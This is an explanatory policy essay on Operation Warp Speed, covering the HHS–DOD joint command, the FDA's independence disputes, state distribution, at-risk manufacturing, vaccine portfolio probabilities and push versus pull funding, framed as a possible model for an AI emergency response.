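# Operation Warp Speed: a joint command for a vaccine emergency, and whether it could serve for AI

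## What Operation Warp Speed was and the divided authority it faced

Operation Warp Speed was the United States government's programme to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which contains the civilian health agencies, ran it jointly with the Department of Defense (DOD). They paid for several vaccines at once, and for the factories to make them, before anyone knew which would work. The first two reached the public in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. A new vaccine has typically taken ten years or more, according to *Federal Efforts Accelerate Vaccine and Therapeutic Development* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

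In April 2021, under President Biden, the departments renamed the partnership the Countermeasures Acceleration Group, though most people still call the whole of it Operation Warp Speed. Some writers on AI policy have since used it as a model for responding to an AI emergency, meaning a fast-moving event in which an AI system, or its theft or misuse, threatens serious harm within hours to months. Whether it suits such an emergency depends partly on what problem the programme solved. Much of that problem was scientific, and the rest was that no single office in 2020 could take a vaccine from the laboratory to patients.

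### The path of one vaccine

Moderna's vaccine is a useful example because it passed through every part of the system. It began at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the HHS agency that conducts and pays for medical research, where scientists at one institute developed it with the company. The first human trial started on 16 March 2020. Trials normally run in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 looks at dosing and short-term side effects in up to several hundred people, and phase 3 tests thousands of people to see whether the vaccine prevents disease.

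Late trials and factories cost far more than early research, and a different HHS office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), pays for them. Congress created BARDA in 2006. It grades products on a nine-step scale, from basic research to a licensed product in use, and relies on the grade when it decides what to fund. BARDA was already at work before Operation Warp Speed existed, and HHS made development awards to Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and the French company Sanofi in March and April 2020.

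Next came permission. A company normally cannot market a vaccine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also part of HHS, has licensed it as safe and effective. In an emergency there is a shorter road. Once the HHS Secretary has declared that circumstances justify it, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unlicensed medical product while the declaration lasts. The law sets four main tests, as GAO summarises them:

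- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- on the evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective;
- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The FDA can authorize a product for emergency use if it "may be effective", a lower standard than a licence requires. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA went beyond that minimum and told companies it would want at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results. The two vaccines authorized in December 2020 had each shown about 95 percent efficacy, and researchers had monitored trial volunteers for side effects for about two months. The FDA can also revoke an authorization if later data are unfavourable.

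An authorized vaccine still needs a queue and a delivery system, and both belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency within HHS. An outside committee advises the CDC on who should go first; in December 2020 it put health workers and residents of long-term care homes at the head of the line. The CDC also held the shipping contract. McKesson, a drug wholesaler, had won it in competitive bidding in 2016, with an option for pandemic vaccines, and had distributed the H1N1 influenza vaccine in 2009 and 2010. (Pfizer shipped its own doses.)

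DOD was good at buying and moving things in very large quantities. It signed contracts with the vaccine companies on HHS's behalf, and its officers worked on supply, production and distribution. HHS could not easily replace them. According to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), the departments agreed that DOD would keep helping HHS with purchasing until at least September 2023, well over a year after the joint programme ended.

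The federal government allocated vaccine to 64 states, territories and cities, called jurisdictions, which controlled the last stage of distribution. Hospitals, pharmacies and clinics placed orders, and the jurisdiction approved them up to a cap that depended on its allocation. The nurse or pharmacist who gave the injection usually did not work for a federal agency.

### Fragmented authority, and why it existed

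This is a case of fragmented authority, in which the powers, money and skills needed for one task belong to several bodies, none of which can direct the others. The definition fits 2020 with a qualification, since NIH, BARDA, the FDA and the CDC all sit inside HHS and so formally already had one superior, the HHS Secretary. But they had separate budgets and habits. Of the almost $10 billion that Congress first directed to the effort, more than $6.5 billion was for BARDA and $3 billion for NIH.

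Authority was harder to unify outside HHS. The HHS Secretary cannot give orders to DOD, and only the President has authority over both. The states are even further outside a common chain of command. According to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), the CDC's advice on who should be vaccinated first did not bind them, although HHS maintained that its Secretary could issue directives on eligibility.

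Some of these divisions of authority were deliberate. Until 1972 NIH both researched vaccines and licensed them; its Division of Biologics Standards licensed the rubella vaccine in June 1969. In July 1972 the government moved the division to the FDA to resolve the tension between its roles as innovator and regulator, according to the National Library of Medicine. *Organizational Changes*, a history of the regulation of biological products, gives a more critical reason, that the division had never set up a review of effectiveness equivalent to the one for drugs. The two accounts are compatible, because people who help to invent vaccines may well be slow to check whether the old ones work.

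The same reasoning supports keeping the regulator separate from the buyer, since a buyer who has paid for 100 million doses in advance badly wants the vaccine approved. The programme faced this problem almost at once. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre that reviews vaccines, had helped draft the plan for Operation Warp Speed and then worked on it, so he had to recuse himself from reviewing COVID-19 products. He soon left the programme and went back to reviewing, a move that former senior FDA leaders welcomed, according to Citeline's *COVID-19 Staff Shakeup*. In June 2020 the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, faced questions about the departure at a House hearing. He answered that the agency "drew a bright line", gave technical help to companies, and made no decisions for the programme, as Williams reported in *Hahn Vows Regulatory Independence From Operation Warp Speed*.

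The FDA's legal separation from the programme was limited. Its commissioner issues emergency use authorizations under power that the HHS Secretary delegates, as GAO notes, and the same Secretary co-chaired the programme's board. HHS and DOD also described the boundary inconsistently. HHS listed the FDA among the programme's partners in June 2020 but had dropped it by December, while a DOD page from that month, *Operation Warp Speed*, still included it.

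The review stayed separate largely because of how the people involved acted. President Trump repeatedly pressed the FDA to hurry, but Hahn ultimately refused to cut corners on the vaccines, according to Perrone in *Former FDA chief on the case for a more independent agency*. Hahn has since said there is a strong case for restructuring the agency to shield it from outside pressure, which suggests he did not think the existing protection was enough.

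Other divisions had more ordinary origins. NIH mostly supports research and BARDA pays companies to finish products, and the two jobs call for different staff. States run vaccination because the Constitution leaves most public health power with them and because they know their own clinics. The separation between DOD's contracting officers and HHS's vaccine money arose because the civilian health agencies had rarely needed to buy on a wartime scale, and it served no protective purpose.

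This difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the programme. The departments could join BARDA's money to the Army's buyers without giving up an obvious safeguard. If they had also put the FDA's reviewers under the people buying the doses, they would have saved perhaps a few weeks and lost the independent judgment that gave the public a reason to accept the vaccine.

### From emergency to dissolution

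The HHS Secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, and the President declared a national emergency on 13 March. The announcement of Operation Warp Speed came 63 days later, 105 days after the first declaration. That gap roughly measures how long it took to decide on a joint effort, but it overstates the delay in the work itself, because Moderna's first trial and the three early development awards all happened during it.

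| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | HHS Secretary declares a public health emergency, backdated to 27 January |
| 13 March 2020 | President declares a national emergency |
| 16 March 2020 | Moderna's vaccine enters its first human trial |
| 15 May 2020 | Administration announces Operation Warp Speed |
| June 2020 | HHS and DOD set up the partnership in a memorandum of understanding |
| 27 July 2020 | Pfizer's and Moderna's phase 3 trials begin |
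| 11 December 2020 | FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use |
| 14 December 2020 | Vaccination of the public begins |
| 18 December 2020 | FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |
| 20 January 2021 | Government stops using the name Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 February 2021 | FDA authorizes Johnson & Johnson's vaccine |
| April 2021 | HHS and DOD rename the partnership and set an end date |
| 31 December 2021 | Partnership dissolves and HHS takes over its work |

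The June 2020 memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between agencies on who does what, created no new legal power. It was due to expire on 31 January 2021, during the first vaccinations, but the departments extended it on 14 January and again in April.

One GAO report dates the announcement of Operation Warp Speed to April 2020, while GAO's other reports give 15 May. The dates may differ because officials circulated the plan inside HHS in April and the press first reported it that month.

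### Six vaccines, three technologies

More than 100 COVID-19 vaccines were in development in the spring of 2020. Officials picked 14, planned to narrow the list to about seven, and eventually backed six. They wanted candidates that had good early data and could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, from companies able to produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They also wanted a mix of technologies, so that a flaw in one would not make the whole effort fail, according to GAO's *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021).

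All six vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells, but they present it in different ways. Moderna's vaccine and the one Pfizer developed with the German company BioNTech use messenger RNA, a strand of genetic instructions inside a tiny droplet of fat. The body's cells read the instructions and make the spike. Janssen, which is part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca, working with the University of Oxford, put the gene for the spike into a cold virus that can no longer reproduce, and the virus carries it into the cells. Novavax, and Sanofi with the British company GSK, make the spike protein in a factory and add an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

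The protein method was proven, having already been used for hepatitis B and tetanus vaccines. No vaccine licensed in the United States had used either of the other two methods, but the three vaccines available to Americans during the programme, from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen, all used one of them. If officials had backed only the protein method, they would have had no vaccine to distribute in 2021.

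### The goal and the result

The programme's best-known target, 300 million doses by January 2021, changed over time. In June 2020 the aim was to deliver all 300 million by January 2021, according to HHS's public fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020). By 2 July officials were telling the Senate that they hoped for "up to" 300 million in early 2021, according to testimony in CDC's *Operation Warp Speed*. In the December edition of its fact sheet, HHS kept the 300 million figure but promised only "initial doses" by January.

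The programme was on time under the December wording of its target but not under the June wording, because companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the June target. GAO judged in February that the programme had not yet met its production goal, and noted that the doses released were 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide by the end of March.

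Supply then caught up quickly. In the spring of 2021 the government expected to have enough doses for every adult by the end of May. By September it had acquired over 673 million doses of the three authorized vaccines, enough to fully vaccinate 373 million people, which is more than the whole population. The program missed its target by a few months, but that delay seems minor because the process usually takes a decade.

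Vaccination lagged behind distribution, and its first weeks went slowly. By 27 March 2021 the federal government had distributed about 180.6 million doses, and health care providers had reported administering about 147.8 million of them.

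## How the joint command was built and where its power stopped

Most of the federal government's standard ways of getting agencies to work on a shared problem leave each agency in charge of its own people and money. In a joint command, one leadership team directs the staff, money and contracts of two or more departments toward one goal.

| Form | Who holds the staff and money | What the person in charge can do |
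|---|---|---|
| Task force | Each member's own agency | Call meetings, agree a common line, advise the President |
| Lead agency | Every agency keeps its own | Run the lead agency's programmes and ask the others for support |
| "Czar" | The agencies, apart from a small office, usually in the White House | Press agencies and settle disputes in the President's name |
| Joint command | The departments, which put some of each under one team | Direct the people and contracts under that team |

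The White House Coronavirus Task Force was an example of the first kind. President Trump set it up in January 2020, and Vice President Mike Pence led it from late February. Its members ran or represented agencies that kept their own budgets and contracts. White House officials could still influence what an agency did. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, they began on 26 February to require approval for every media request about the pandemic, after a CDC briefing had angered Trump. That gave them control over what the CDC told reporters, but the task force still had no contracting officer or vaccine budget.

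### Who led, and who answered to whom

Operation Warp Speed was based on a memorandum of understanding that HHS Secretary Alex Azar and Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed on 5 June 2020, three weeks after the public announcement. The two secretaries became co-chairs. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, became chief adviser and oversaw the science. His financial interests in the industry soon caused a dispute. General Gustave Perna, who had led the Army's 190,000-person supply organisation, became chief operating officer.

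Perna ran only part of the operation, despite what his title suggests. That June he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, in *Advance Policy Questions for General Gustave F. Perna* (2020), that only two parts of the programme would report to him, one for supply, production and distribution and the other for security. He reported to Esper. Slaoui was an HHS contractor, and Perna promised to rely heavily on his judgement in scientific matters. So the programme began with two chains of authority, one for each department, which met only at the co-chairs, Azar and Esper. If they had disagreed, only the President could have settled it.

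The departments clarified this arrangement in May 2021, when a new memorandum replaced the January extension. Under the new terms, according to GAO (2021), the HHS Secretary was responsible for overall direction, while DOD officials led three of the five lines of work, including vaccine development. This was closer to what the word "command" implies, but it came after three vaccines had been authorized.

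Published accounts disagree about what the five lines of work were. HHS's online library of programme records lists more than a hundred contracts and related papers but not the memorandum, so outsiders have to rely on officials and auditors. The senators who questioned Perna in June 2020 listed vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests, supply and distribution, and security. DOD's page *Operation Warp Speed* gave the same five in December. GAO counted four in July 2021, leaving out tests. In January 2022 it again counted five, with research, acquisition and contracting as the fifth. The most likely explanation is that the programme dropped testing and made contracting, which everyone had depended on from the start, a separate line.

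The military presence grew as well. Perna asked for 31 officers at the outset, 23 of them colonels or Navy captains, and by September 2021 DOD had assigned 76 people from four armed services. About two-thirds of the programme's leaders were military personnel on an organisation chart dated 30 July 2020 and obtained by the health news site STAT, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Military personnel make up lion's share of Operation Warp Speed leaders*. The proportion is somewhat misleading because a chart of assigned leaders would miss most of the HHS staff who worked on the programme. HHS generally did not assign a fixed number of staff to it, and HHS officials told GAO that hundreds of people at the department's agencies worked on it from their ordinary posts.

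The leaders could also get decisions from the top quickly. The fullest insider account is *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (2022) by Hall and Packard, who were the senior DOD representative and the deputy chief of staff in the programme's last months. They describe an organisation with no formal, step-by-step process for passing papers upward. Its leaders made many decisions on the spot and could reach senior officials "at the touch of a phone" for bigger ones. Both co-chairs were cabinet members, so they could take problems directly to the White House. Hall and Packard also acknowledge that the White House and Congress fully backed the effort and that it never lacked resources. An ordinary programme without that support would not get decisions as quickly, even with the same organisation chart.

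### Borrowed powers

The memorandum created no new legal power, so each department contributed what it already had. HHS had the scientists, the existing development awards, and most of the money, chiefly from the CARES Act, the emergency spending law of March 2020. DOD had experienced contracting officers and the legal authority to use some unusually flexible kinds of agreement.

Existing law already let the two departments work together. Perna told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he would use any purchasing method "authorized by law", mostly established procedures, and he named the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another to obtain goods or services for it. DOD had used that act earlier in the spring to buy medical supplies for HHS. The departments could build the command in weeks because each action had a legal basis in one department or the other, so they did not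 need a new statute.

Pooling their powers gave the two departments no new ones. Neither could license a vaccine by military order or tell a governor how to run a clinic.

### How a production contract reached signature

In August 2020, HHS and DOD announced an agreement under which Moderna would make 100 million vaccine doses while its trials were still running, and the government would own them, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS, DoD partner with Moderna to produce 100 million doses* (2020). Officials have since described to GAO the usual route for such agreements.

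The joint command began with project coordination teams, one for each of the six vaccine companies, made up of HHS and DOD employees and contractors. In the autumn of 2020 each team met its company every day to discuss the company's needs and any scientific or technical problems that might cause delays. Programme officials told GAO that an HHS official led each team and that all six teams came under a vaccine director appointed by DOD. BARDA officials described a looser arrangement, in which the leader could come from BARDA, NIH or DOD. The two departments were most integrated at this level, because an HHS employee could lead a team under a DOD appointee without changing jobs or departments.

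The teams also worked directly with ten to twelve purchasing staff from the DOD office that buys defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a company explained that it needed a second production line, for example, these staff were present and could start turning the need into contract terms without waiting for a formal request to pass between departments. Contracting, legal and scientific experts stayed in constant contact while they worked out the terms.

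The agreement then went to senior officials for approval. They had often heard the case already in working meetings and were ready to review the papers on arrival. Officials in the purchasing office told GAO that this regular access to senior leaders cut months from the normal process. They were judging their own work, but the dates are consistent with their estimate. Perna's nomination hearing was in June, and the Moderna agreement was public by the middle of August.

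DOD signed the contracts, and HHS paid for them. For five of the six companies, DOD used an other transaction agreement, a federal agreement that is exempt from many procurement rules and whose terms the parties negotiate. In May 2021 the two departments set out this division of labour in a separate memorandum on purchasing, under which HHS makes a request and DOD chooses the contracting authority and signs. By then DOD had executed more than $26 billion of contracts for HHS, according to the Department of Defense (2021).

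The weak point was staffing. The same small group handled a very heavy load by working longer hours, and the purchasing office did not get approval for about 75 more employees and contractors until around May 2021, when most of the large vaccine contracts were already in place. DOD had more of the right staff than HHS, but not plenty.

### What the companies saw

GAO interviewed or received written answers from all six vaccine companies in June and July 2021, and representatives of two described early problems coordinating with the government. They had sometimes reported the same information several times to different agencies, or to different groups within one agency. This took time, distracted them, and left them confused about who in the government made the decisions.

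Both companies also told GAO that matters improved as they kept working with the same officials. Another company said regular contact with the agencies helped it improve its rollout plans, and another praised the guidance it received at each stage of its trials. Two complaints out of six, both about the early period, do not amount to a failure. But the teams were set up to give each company a single point of contact, and at least two companies lacked one for a while.

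The programme's master schedule had a similar defect. In June 2020 Perna promised senators an integrated schedule that would track every candidate from trials to distribution and help leaders make timely decisions. GAO examined the May 2021 version and found that it covered hundreds of tasks but lacked many of the links showing which later tasks a delay would push back. GAO also could not find a valid critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which determines the earliest possible finishing date. The vaccines arrived anyway, and people in daily contact probably knew much of what the schedule left out. That works for a team of this size focused on one problem, but the knowledge would be harder to pass on to anyone else.

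Some critics thought the new structure made matters worse. *Too Many Generals?*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet, warned that the programme added more layers and a new group of leaders to an already complex network. Members of Congress asked HHS to explain why BARDA's scientists had lost leading positions on vaccine contracts. Part of this was a quarrel over status, but BARDA had managed such contracts for years, and if its experts had less say over them, the programme could have lost some knowledge as it gained speed.

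### The FDA and the two-month rule

The FDA stayed outside the command by design. GAO described the FDA's emergency authorizations as "a separate effort" from the programme, and Perna told the senators that Congress had given the agency its own statutory role and that he would rely on it, with no shortcuts. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's centre for drugs, recused herself on joining the programme in May 2020, as Marks did, and then stepped away from her post for a time to lead the work on treatments.

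FDA staff heard that Marks had come back within days because the programme already had enough experts. According to Pharma Manufacturing, a source told Politico that Marks had "left in disgust" after clashing with Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, over which vaccines should have priority. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but if the story is right, a White House official outside the joint command was arguing over its choice of vaccines in its first week.

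The bigger conflict came that autumn, when the FDA wanted to tell companies in writing what it would expect before authorizing a vaccine. Its draft guidance asked them to follow trial volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose, so that at least half would have had two months or more for a serious side effect to appear. Vaccines go to healthy people, so the agency demands strong evidence of safety. Given when the trials had started, waiting that long would also make it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November.

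The agency sent the draft to the White House budget office on 21 September, where it stalled with Mark Meadows, the President's chief of staff, according to The New York Times. Meadows told Hahn, the FDA commissioner, to drop the guidance because it was unnecessary and would delay approval. Meadows, Trump and Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law and adviser, had each called Hahn to urge faster emergency authorization of vaccines and treatments. A senior official, speaking for the administration, said there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the extra requirement, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *White House blocks updated FDA guidelines on vaccine approval*.

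On 6 October the FDA got round the White House by publishing the same standard in briefing papers for its outside advisory committee on vaccines. Such papers carry less weight than formal guidance, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*. They also summarised advice that the agency had already given to vaccine developers, so the companies knew what the reviewers wanted whether or not the White House released the guidance. That afternoon the budget office cleared the original document, to the surprise of the FDA's own leaders. Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job" on Twitter that night, according to Roll Call (2020).

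Blocking the formal guidance achieved little, partly because the guidance was never binding. The White House could hold up the document, but FDA reviewers would still decide whether an application had enough data, and a company that applied early risked a public refusal. To change the outcome, the administration would have had to overrule the FDA on an actual vaccine. The HHS Secretary probably had the legal means to try, since the commissioner's power to authorize vaccines is delegated by the Secretary. Doing so would have been very visible, a few weeks before an election and with the press already reporting on the dispute.

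Hahn later told a House panel that he had objected to attempts to alter the guidance and that he "totally supported the science and the clinical data behind it", Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. Earlier in 2020, under the same commissioner and the same law, the FDA had yielded to the President's wish to authorize the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. One difference when it stood firm on vaccines was that by October it had told companies and the public its standard, and would have had to back down publicly.

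In these accounts, the pressure came from the White House, not from Slaoui or Perna. The dispute therefore suggests that a regulator outside a joint command can still face pressure from the President, to whom everyone in the command answers. It is only weak evidence that the command itself would leave a regulator alone.

### The states

The programme could share information with the 64 jurisdictions, propose dates, offer help and make requests, but it could not give them orders. Its leaders knew this. In *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, his testimony to the Senate in February 2021, Perna (2021) said that vaccine administration was "outside the scope of the operation's mission".

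The programme still coordinated closely with the CDC and the states. Simunaci reported for the Defense Department, in *Technology, Expertise Help Determine Vaccine Distribution*, that ten military officers worked inside the CDC. With CDC staff they formed regional teams that spoke to state health officials every day and sometimes sent people to help on site. The programme rehearsed distribution with the CDC and the states every week. It agreed terms for sharing vaccination data with all 64 jurisdictions, because the federal government could not otherwise have tracked doses after they left federal control. Every morning a central operations room held a call on which each jurisdiction could raise problems with the programme's leaders.

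The programme did not have to persuade states to do work that it could arrange with private firms. It signed up CVS, Walgreens and a third company to vaccinate people in long-term care at 70,000 sites, which took a difficult job off the states. Elsewhere, if a state lacked nurses or ordered fewer doses than it could have had, Perna's officers could see the shortfall in their data and phone about it, but they could not make the state change course.

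### Was the military essential?

Hall and Packard argue that DOD's contribution was essential. In their view, DOD was uniquely placed to bring many separate organisations together in a crisis because it already had the people, tools and habits for it. Their specific examples are more persuasive than this general claim. DOD used one of its logistics contracts to help set up clinical trial sites at 61 locations. The Army Corps of Engineers supported $1.2 billion of construction in the supply chain and, by their account, took months off several building schedules. Six military logisticians worked at key points in the manufacturing and supply chains, where they could deal with a shortage before it stopped production.

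Hall and Packard were praising their own organisation, and so was Matthew Hepburn, the programme's vaccine lead, who called DOD's role "transformative" in Military Health System's *Hepburn* (2020). But HHS and NIH officials, who had no obvious reason to flatter the military, largely agreed. They told GAO that their scientific expertise and DOD's skill in planning, logistics and contracting were both necessary. Late in 2021, as HHS prepared to take over the work, its own assessments found that it lacked staff for several of the jobs DOD had been doing.

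The opposite case is that DOD supplied logistics to a programme that relied on HHS's science, money and earlier preparation. Much of the evidence for this comes from the military side. Before his confirmation, Perna told senators that BARDA and its parent office had started work with DOD in late January and had laid "a very solid foundation" for the programme. HHS provided the great majority of the early investment. Distribution ran through a CDC contract and ordering system that handled routine vaccines every year. In *Operation Warp Speed refines vaccine delivery plan* (Simunaci, 2020), Paul Ostrowski, who directed the programme's supply and distribution, credited the agency for that experience. On this view, HHS could have done the same with a few hundred more buyers and engineers, and the generals filled in for people the department should already have had.

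The two cases differ mainly over what HHS could have done without help. In the spring of 2020 HHS could not have hired the people it needed in time, so DOD was very probably essential to the pace of contracting and factory building that year. Most of what DOD contributed was buying, construction management and logistics, which civilians also do, so the task does not necessarily require soldiers. The military's advantage was that it already employed such people and could reassign them within days.

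Of the six companies, Pfizer depended least on the joint command, and its vaccine was the first that Americans received. It paid for its own research and development and shipped its own doses. Under a July 2020 order, the government would pay Pfizer only for vaccine the FDA had cleared.

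## Paying for vaccines before anyone knew they worked

Pfizer was to be paid on delivery, as in most purchases. The other five companies received money much earlier, during their trials or before the largest ones had begun. A good part of the money paid for at-risk manufacturing, which means making a product in quantity before its trials end, knowing it may have to be thrown away.

Unprompted, companies normally wait for trial results before they build a vaccine factory. D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that fewer than 7 percent of vaccine candidates from outside industry are ever licensed. A company that built a factory for every early candidate would therefore waste most of them.

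### Where the time came from

Traditionally a company finishes its animal studies, runs the three phases of human trials one after another, applies for a licence, and builds large-scale production near the end. It makes some vaccine earlier because the FDA reviews the manufacturing process before granting a licence. In 2020 the companies did as many of these steps as they could at the same time. GAO's February 2021 audit, *Operation Warp Speed*, found that they combined or overlapped trial phases and that some ran certain animal studies during the human trials. Some could also use data from earlier vaccines built on the same technology. The programme was helping to prepare phase 3 trials while companies were still applying to start phase 1. Moderna began phase 3 nineteen weeks after its first human trial opened.

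The FDA also worked faster. It let companies overlap phases, moved staff onto COVID-19 vaccines and reviewed trial data as they came in. According to D'Souza and colleagues, the agency once went from a letter to published guidance in two weeks, which typically takes a year. A company that knows early what evidence reviewers want can design its large trial once. The programme also worked with the FDA and the companies to agree on common endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures, so that reviewers could judge the vaccines by similar tests.

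The companies still ran the trials. GAO sent all six a questionnaire based on HHS's nine-step readiness scale and concluded that development had generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations. Every company collected safety and antibody data from a small group of volunteers before testing its vaccine on thousands. The phase 3 trials were larger than usual, and the FDA kept its two-month follow-up rule.

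Nearly all the added risk was financial and fell on the government, though supporters of the programme often say there was no other kind. When a company starts human trials before it has finished certain animal studies, the first volunteers also take on a little extra risk. Authorization after so short a follow-up also leaves rarer or later effects for doctors to find afterwards, and the companies kept following their volunteers partly for this reason.

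Much of that money went into production. Planning, equipping and staffing a vaccine plant can take months or years, and regulators must then check that it follows good manufacturing practice. By January 2021 five of the six companies were producing at commercial scale, although the FDA had authorized only two of their vaccines.

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that the United States would finish vaccinating in July 2021 with the at-risk capacity it had paid for, and in October 2021 if it had paid for none. The three-month gain follows closely from their assumption that building capacity early brings a successful vaccine forward by three to six months, so it is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. They also calculated that the country could have finished in March if it had paid for a little over twice as much capacity.

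More capacity saves time because the number of doses factories can make each month determines how long people wait. If a country needs a year to vaccinate everyone, doubling its capacity cuts that to six months. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the last person in the original queue would then be vaccinated six months sooner, but someone one month into it only two weeks sooner.

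A company has little reason to buy that extra speed. Suppose a government agrees to pay $40 a person to vaccinate a billion people. The company receives $40 billion whether it delivers in one month or in twelve, but the one-month schedule needs twelve times the capacity. At 2020 prices, a buyer paid at most about $40 for a course of vaccine that economists valued in the thousands of dollars. Almost all the benefit of speed goes to other people, so if the government wanted factories early, it had to pay for them.

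### Why the four best candidates make a poor set of four

Because officials paid early, they had to choose vaccine candidates before the results were in. A calculation that D'Souza and colleagues took from Athey and colleagues shows why it would have been a mistake to fund the candidates in order of their chance of success.

In the underlying model, a vaccine can fail at four levels. There is a 10 percent chance that no vaccine works against COVID-19. Each technology then has a 20 percent chance of proving unsuitable, raised to 40 percent for messenger RNA because no company had ever brought a messenger RNA vaccine to market. Each variety of a technology has another 20 percent chance of failing, and a candidate already in phase 3 has a 50 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. A phase 3 candidate therefore has a 28.8 percent chance of success if it uses a proven technology (0.9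 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5) and a 21.6 percent chance if it uses messenger RNA (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5).

In August 2020 four candidates each had an estimated 28.8 percent chance of success. Three were inactivated vaccines, which contain killed virus, and the fourth was a viral vector, the type that Janssen and AstraZeneca made. If their failures were independent, the chance that all four would fail was 0.712 to the fourth power, or 25.7 percent, and the chance of at least one success was 74.3 percent.

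The failures are correlated, because a flaw in the inactivated-virus method would make three of the four vaccines fail together. If a working vaccine is possible at all, at least one of the three inactivated vaccines succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³), which is 0.56, and the viral vector succeeds with probability 0.32. Both groups then fail with probability 0.44 × 0.68, or about 0.30. Multiplying the remaining 0.70 by 0.9, the probability that a working vaccine is possible, gives 63.1 percent, about eleven points below the result if the failures were independent.

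Now replace one inactivated vaccine with a messenger RNA candidate that is worse on its own.

| Four candidates, all in phase 3 | Chance of at least one success if failures were independent | Chance once shared failures count |
|---|---|---|
| Three inactivated, one viral vector | 74.3% | 63.1% |
| Two inactivated, one viral vector, one messenger RNA | 71.7% | 65.8% |

The swap gives a worse figure in the middle column but a better one in the last. A third inactivated vaccine adds little, because it helps only if the method works and the other two candidates both fail for their own reasons. The messenger RNA candidate could still succeed even if the inactivated method fails. The gain is only 2.7 percentage points, but each point is worth a great deal when a successful vaccine spares the country trillions in losses.

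Operation Warp Speed backed no inactivated vaccine, and two of its six candidates used messenger RNA, which some scientists thought had almost no chance of becoming a practical vaccine. The same method gives its portfolio about a 68 percent chance of producing at least one success, with both messenger RNA vaccines and one viral vector vaccine in phase 3 and the other three candidates in phase 2. The government was committing billions of dollars to an effort that, by this estimate, had nearly a one-in-three chance of producing no successful vaccine.

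Several economists thought Operation Warp Speed should have funded more vaccine candidates. Shortly before the programme began, Athey and three colleagues argued in *The New York Times* that the United States should spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. Later work with Ahuja estimated that the best American portfolio was 27 candidates, for about $55 billion, with more capacity for those likelier to succeed. By these economists' figure, the programme spent about $18 billion on its six. Under the model, 20 candidates would have raised the chance of success to only about 87 percent, and no portfolio could exceed 90 percent, because the model assumes a one in ten chance that no vaccine would work against COVID-19. Athey and colleagues also report that half the recommended budget would have kept 91 percent of the net benefit.

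The results were much better than the model predicted. Four of the six vaccines received emergency use authorization in the United States and a fifth received similar permission in the European Union, although the model had given no candidate more than a 29 percent chance of success. Ahuja and colleagues say that this may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated either the vaccines' chances or how strongly those chances were linked. Athey and colleagues add that officials may have known things about particular candidates that outsiders did not. If so, six may have been about the right number to fund. But better information would also strengthen the argument for building more capacity for those six, and the country lacked capacity in January 2021.

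### Push, pull and the cost of a long shot

A government can fund risky work by paying a developer's costs in advance, whether or not the product succeeds (push funding), or by promising payment only if it succeeds (pull funding). Under pull funding, taxpayers pay nothing for failures, but it can cost them far more than push funding when the government wants developers to work on products that are unlikely to succeed.

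D'Souza and colleagues show this with two firms, but the method is clearer with five. Suppose five firms must each spend $1 billion to develop a vaccine and build capacity for it, and their chances of success are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Production itself costs nothing, the firms are indifferent to risk, and each takes part if it expects at least to break even. The buyer must offer every firm the same price, perhaps because the law requires it or because only the firms know their own chances.

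| Firm's chance of success | Payment on success that just covers its $1 billion | Expected profit if every success earns $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.0 billion | $4 billion |
| 40% | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 30% | $3.3 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $5.0 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10.0 billion | nothing |

To bring in the weakest firm, the buyer must offer every firm $10 billion for a success. The firms' chances add up to 1.5 expected successes, so pure pull costs an expected $15 billion. Pure push costs $5 billion, which covers the firms' expenses. The $10 billion difference is the sum of the last column, and it is profit for firms that would have taken part for less.

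Most of that cost comes from the last firm. Without it, the buyer could offer $5 billion for each success and expect to pay $7 billion in total, so including the 10 percent candidate adds $8 billion under pull funding. Push funding would cover the same candidate for $1 billion. A buyer who wants long shots in its portfolio therefore has a strong reason to pay at least part of the costs in advance.

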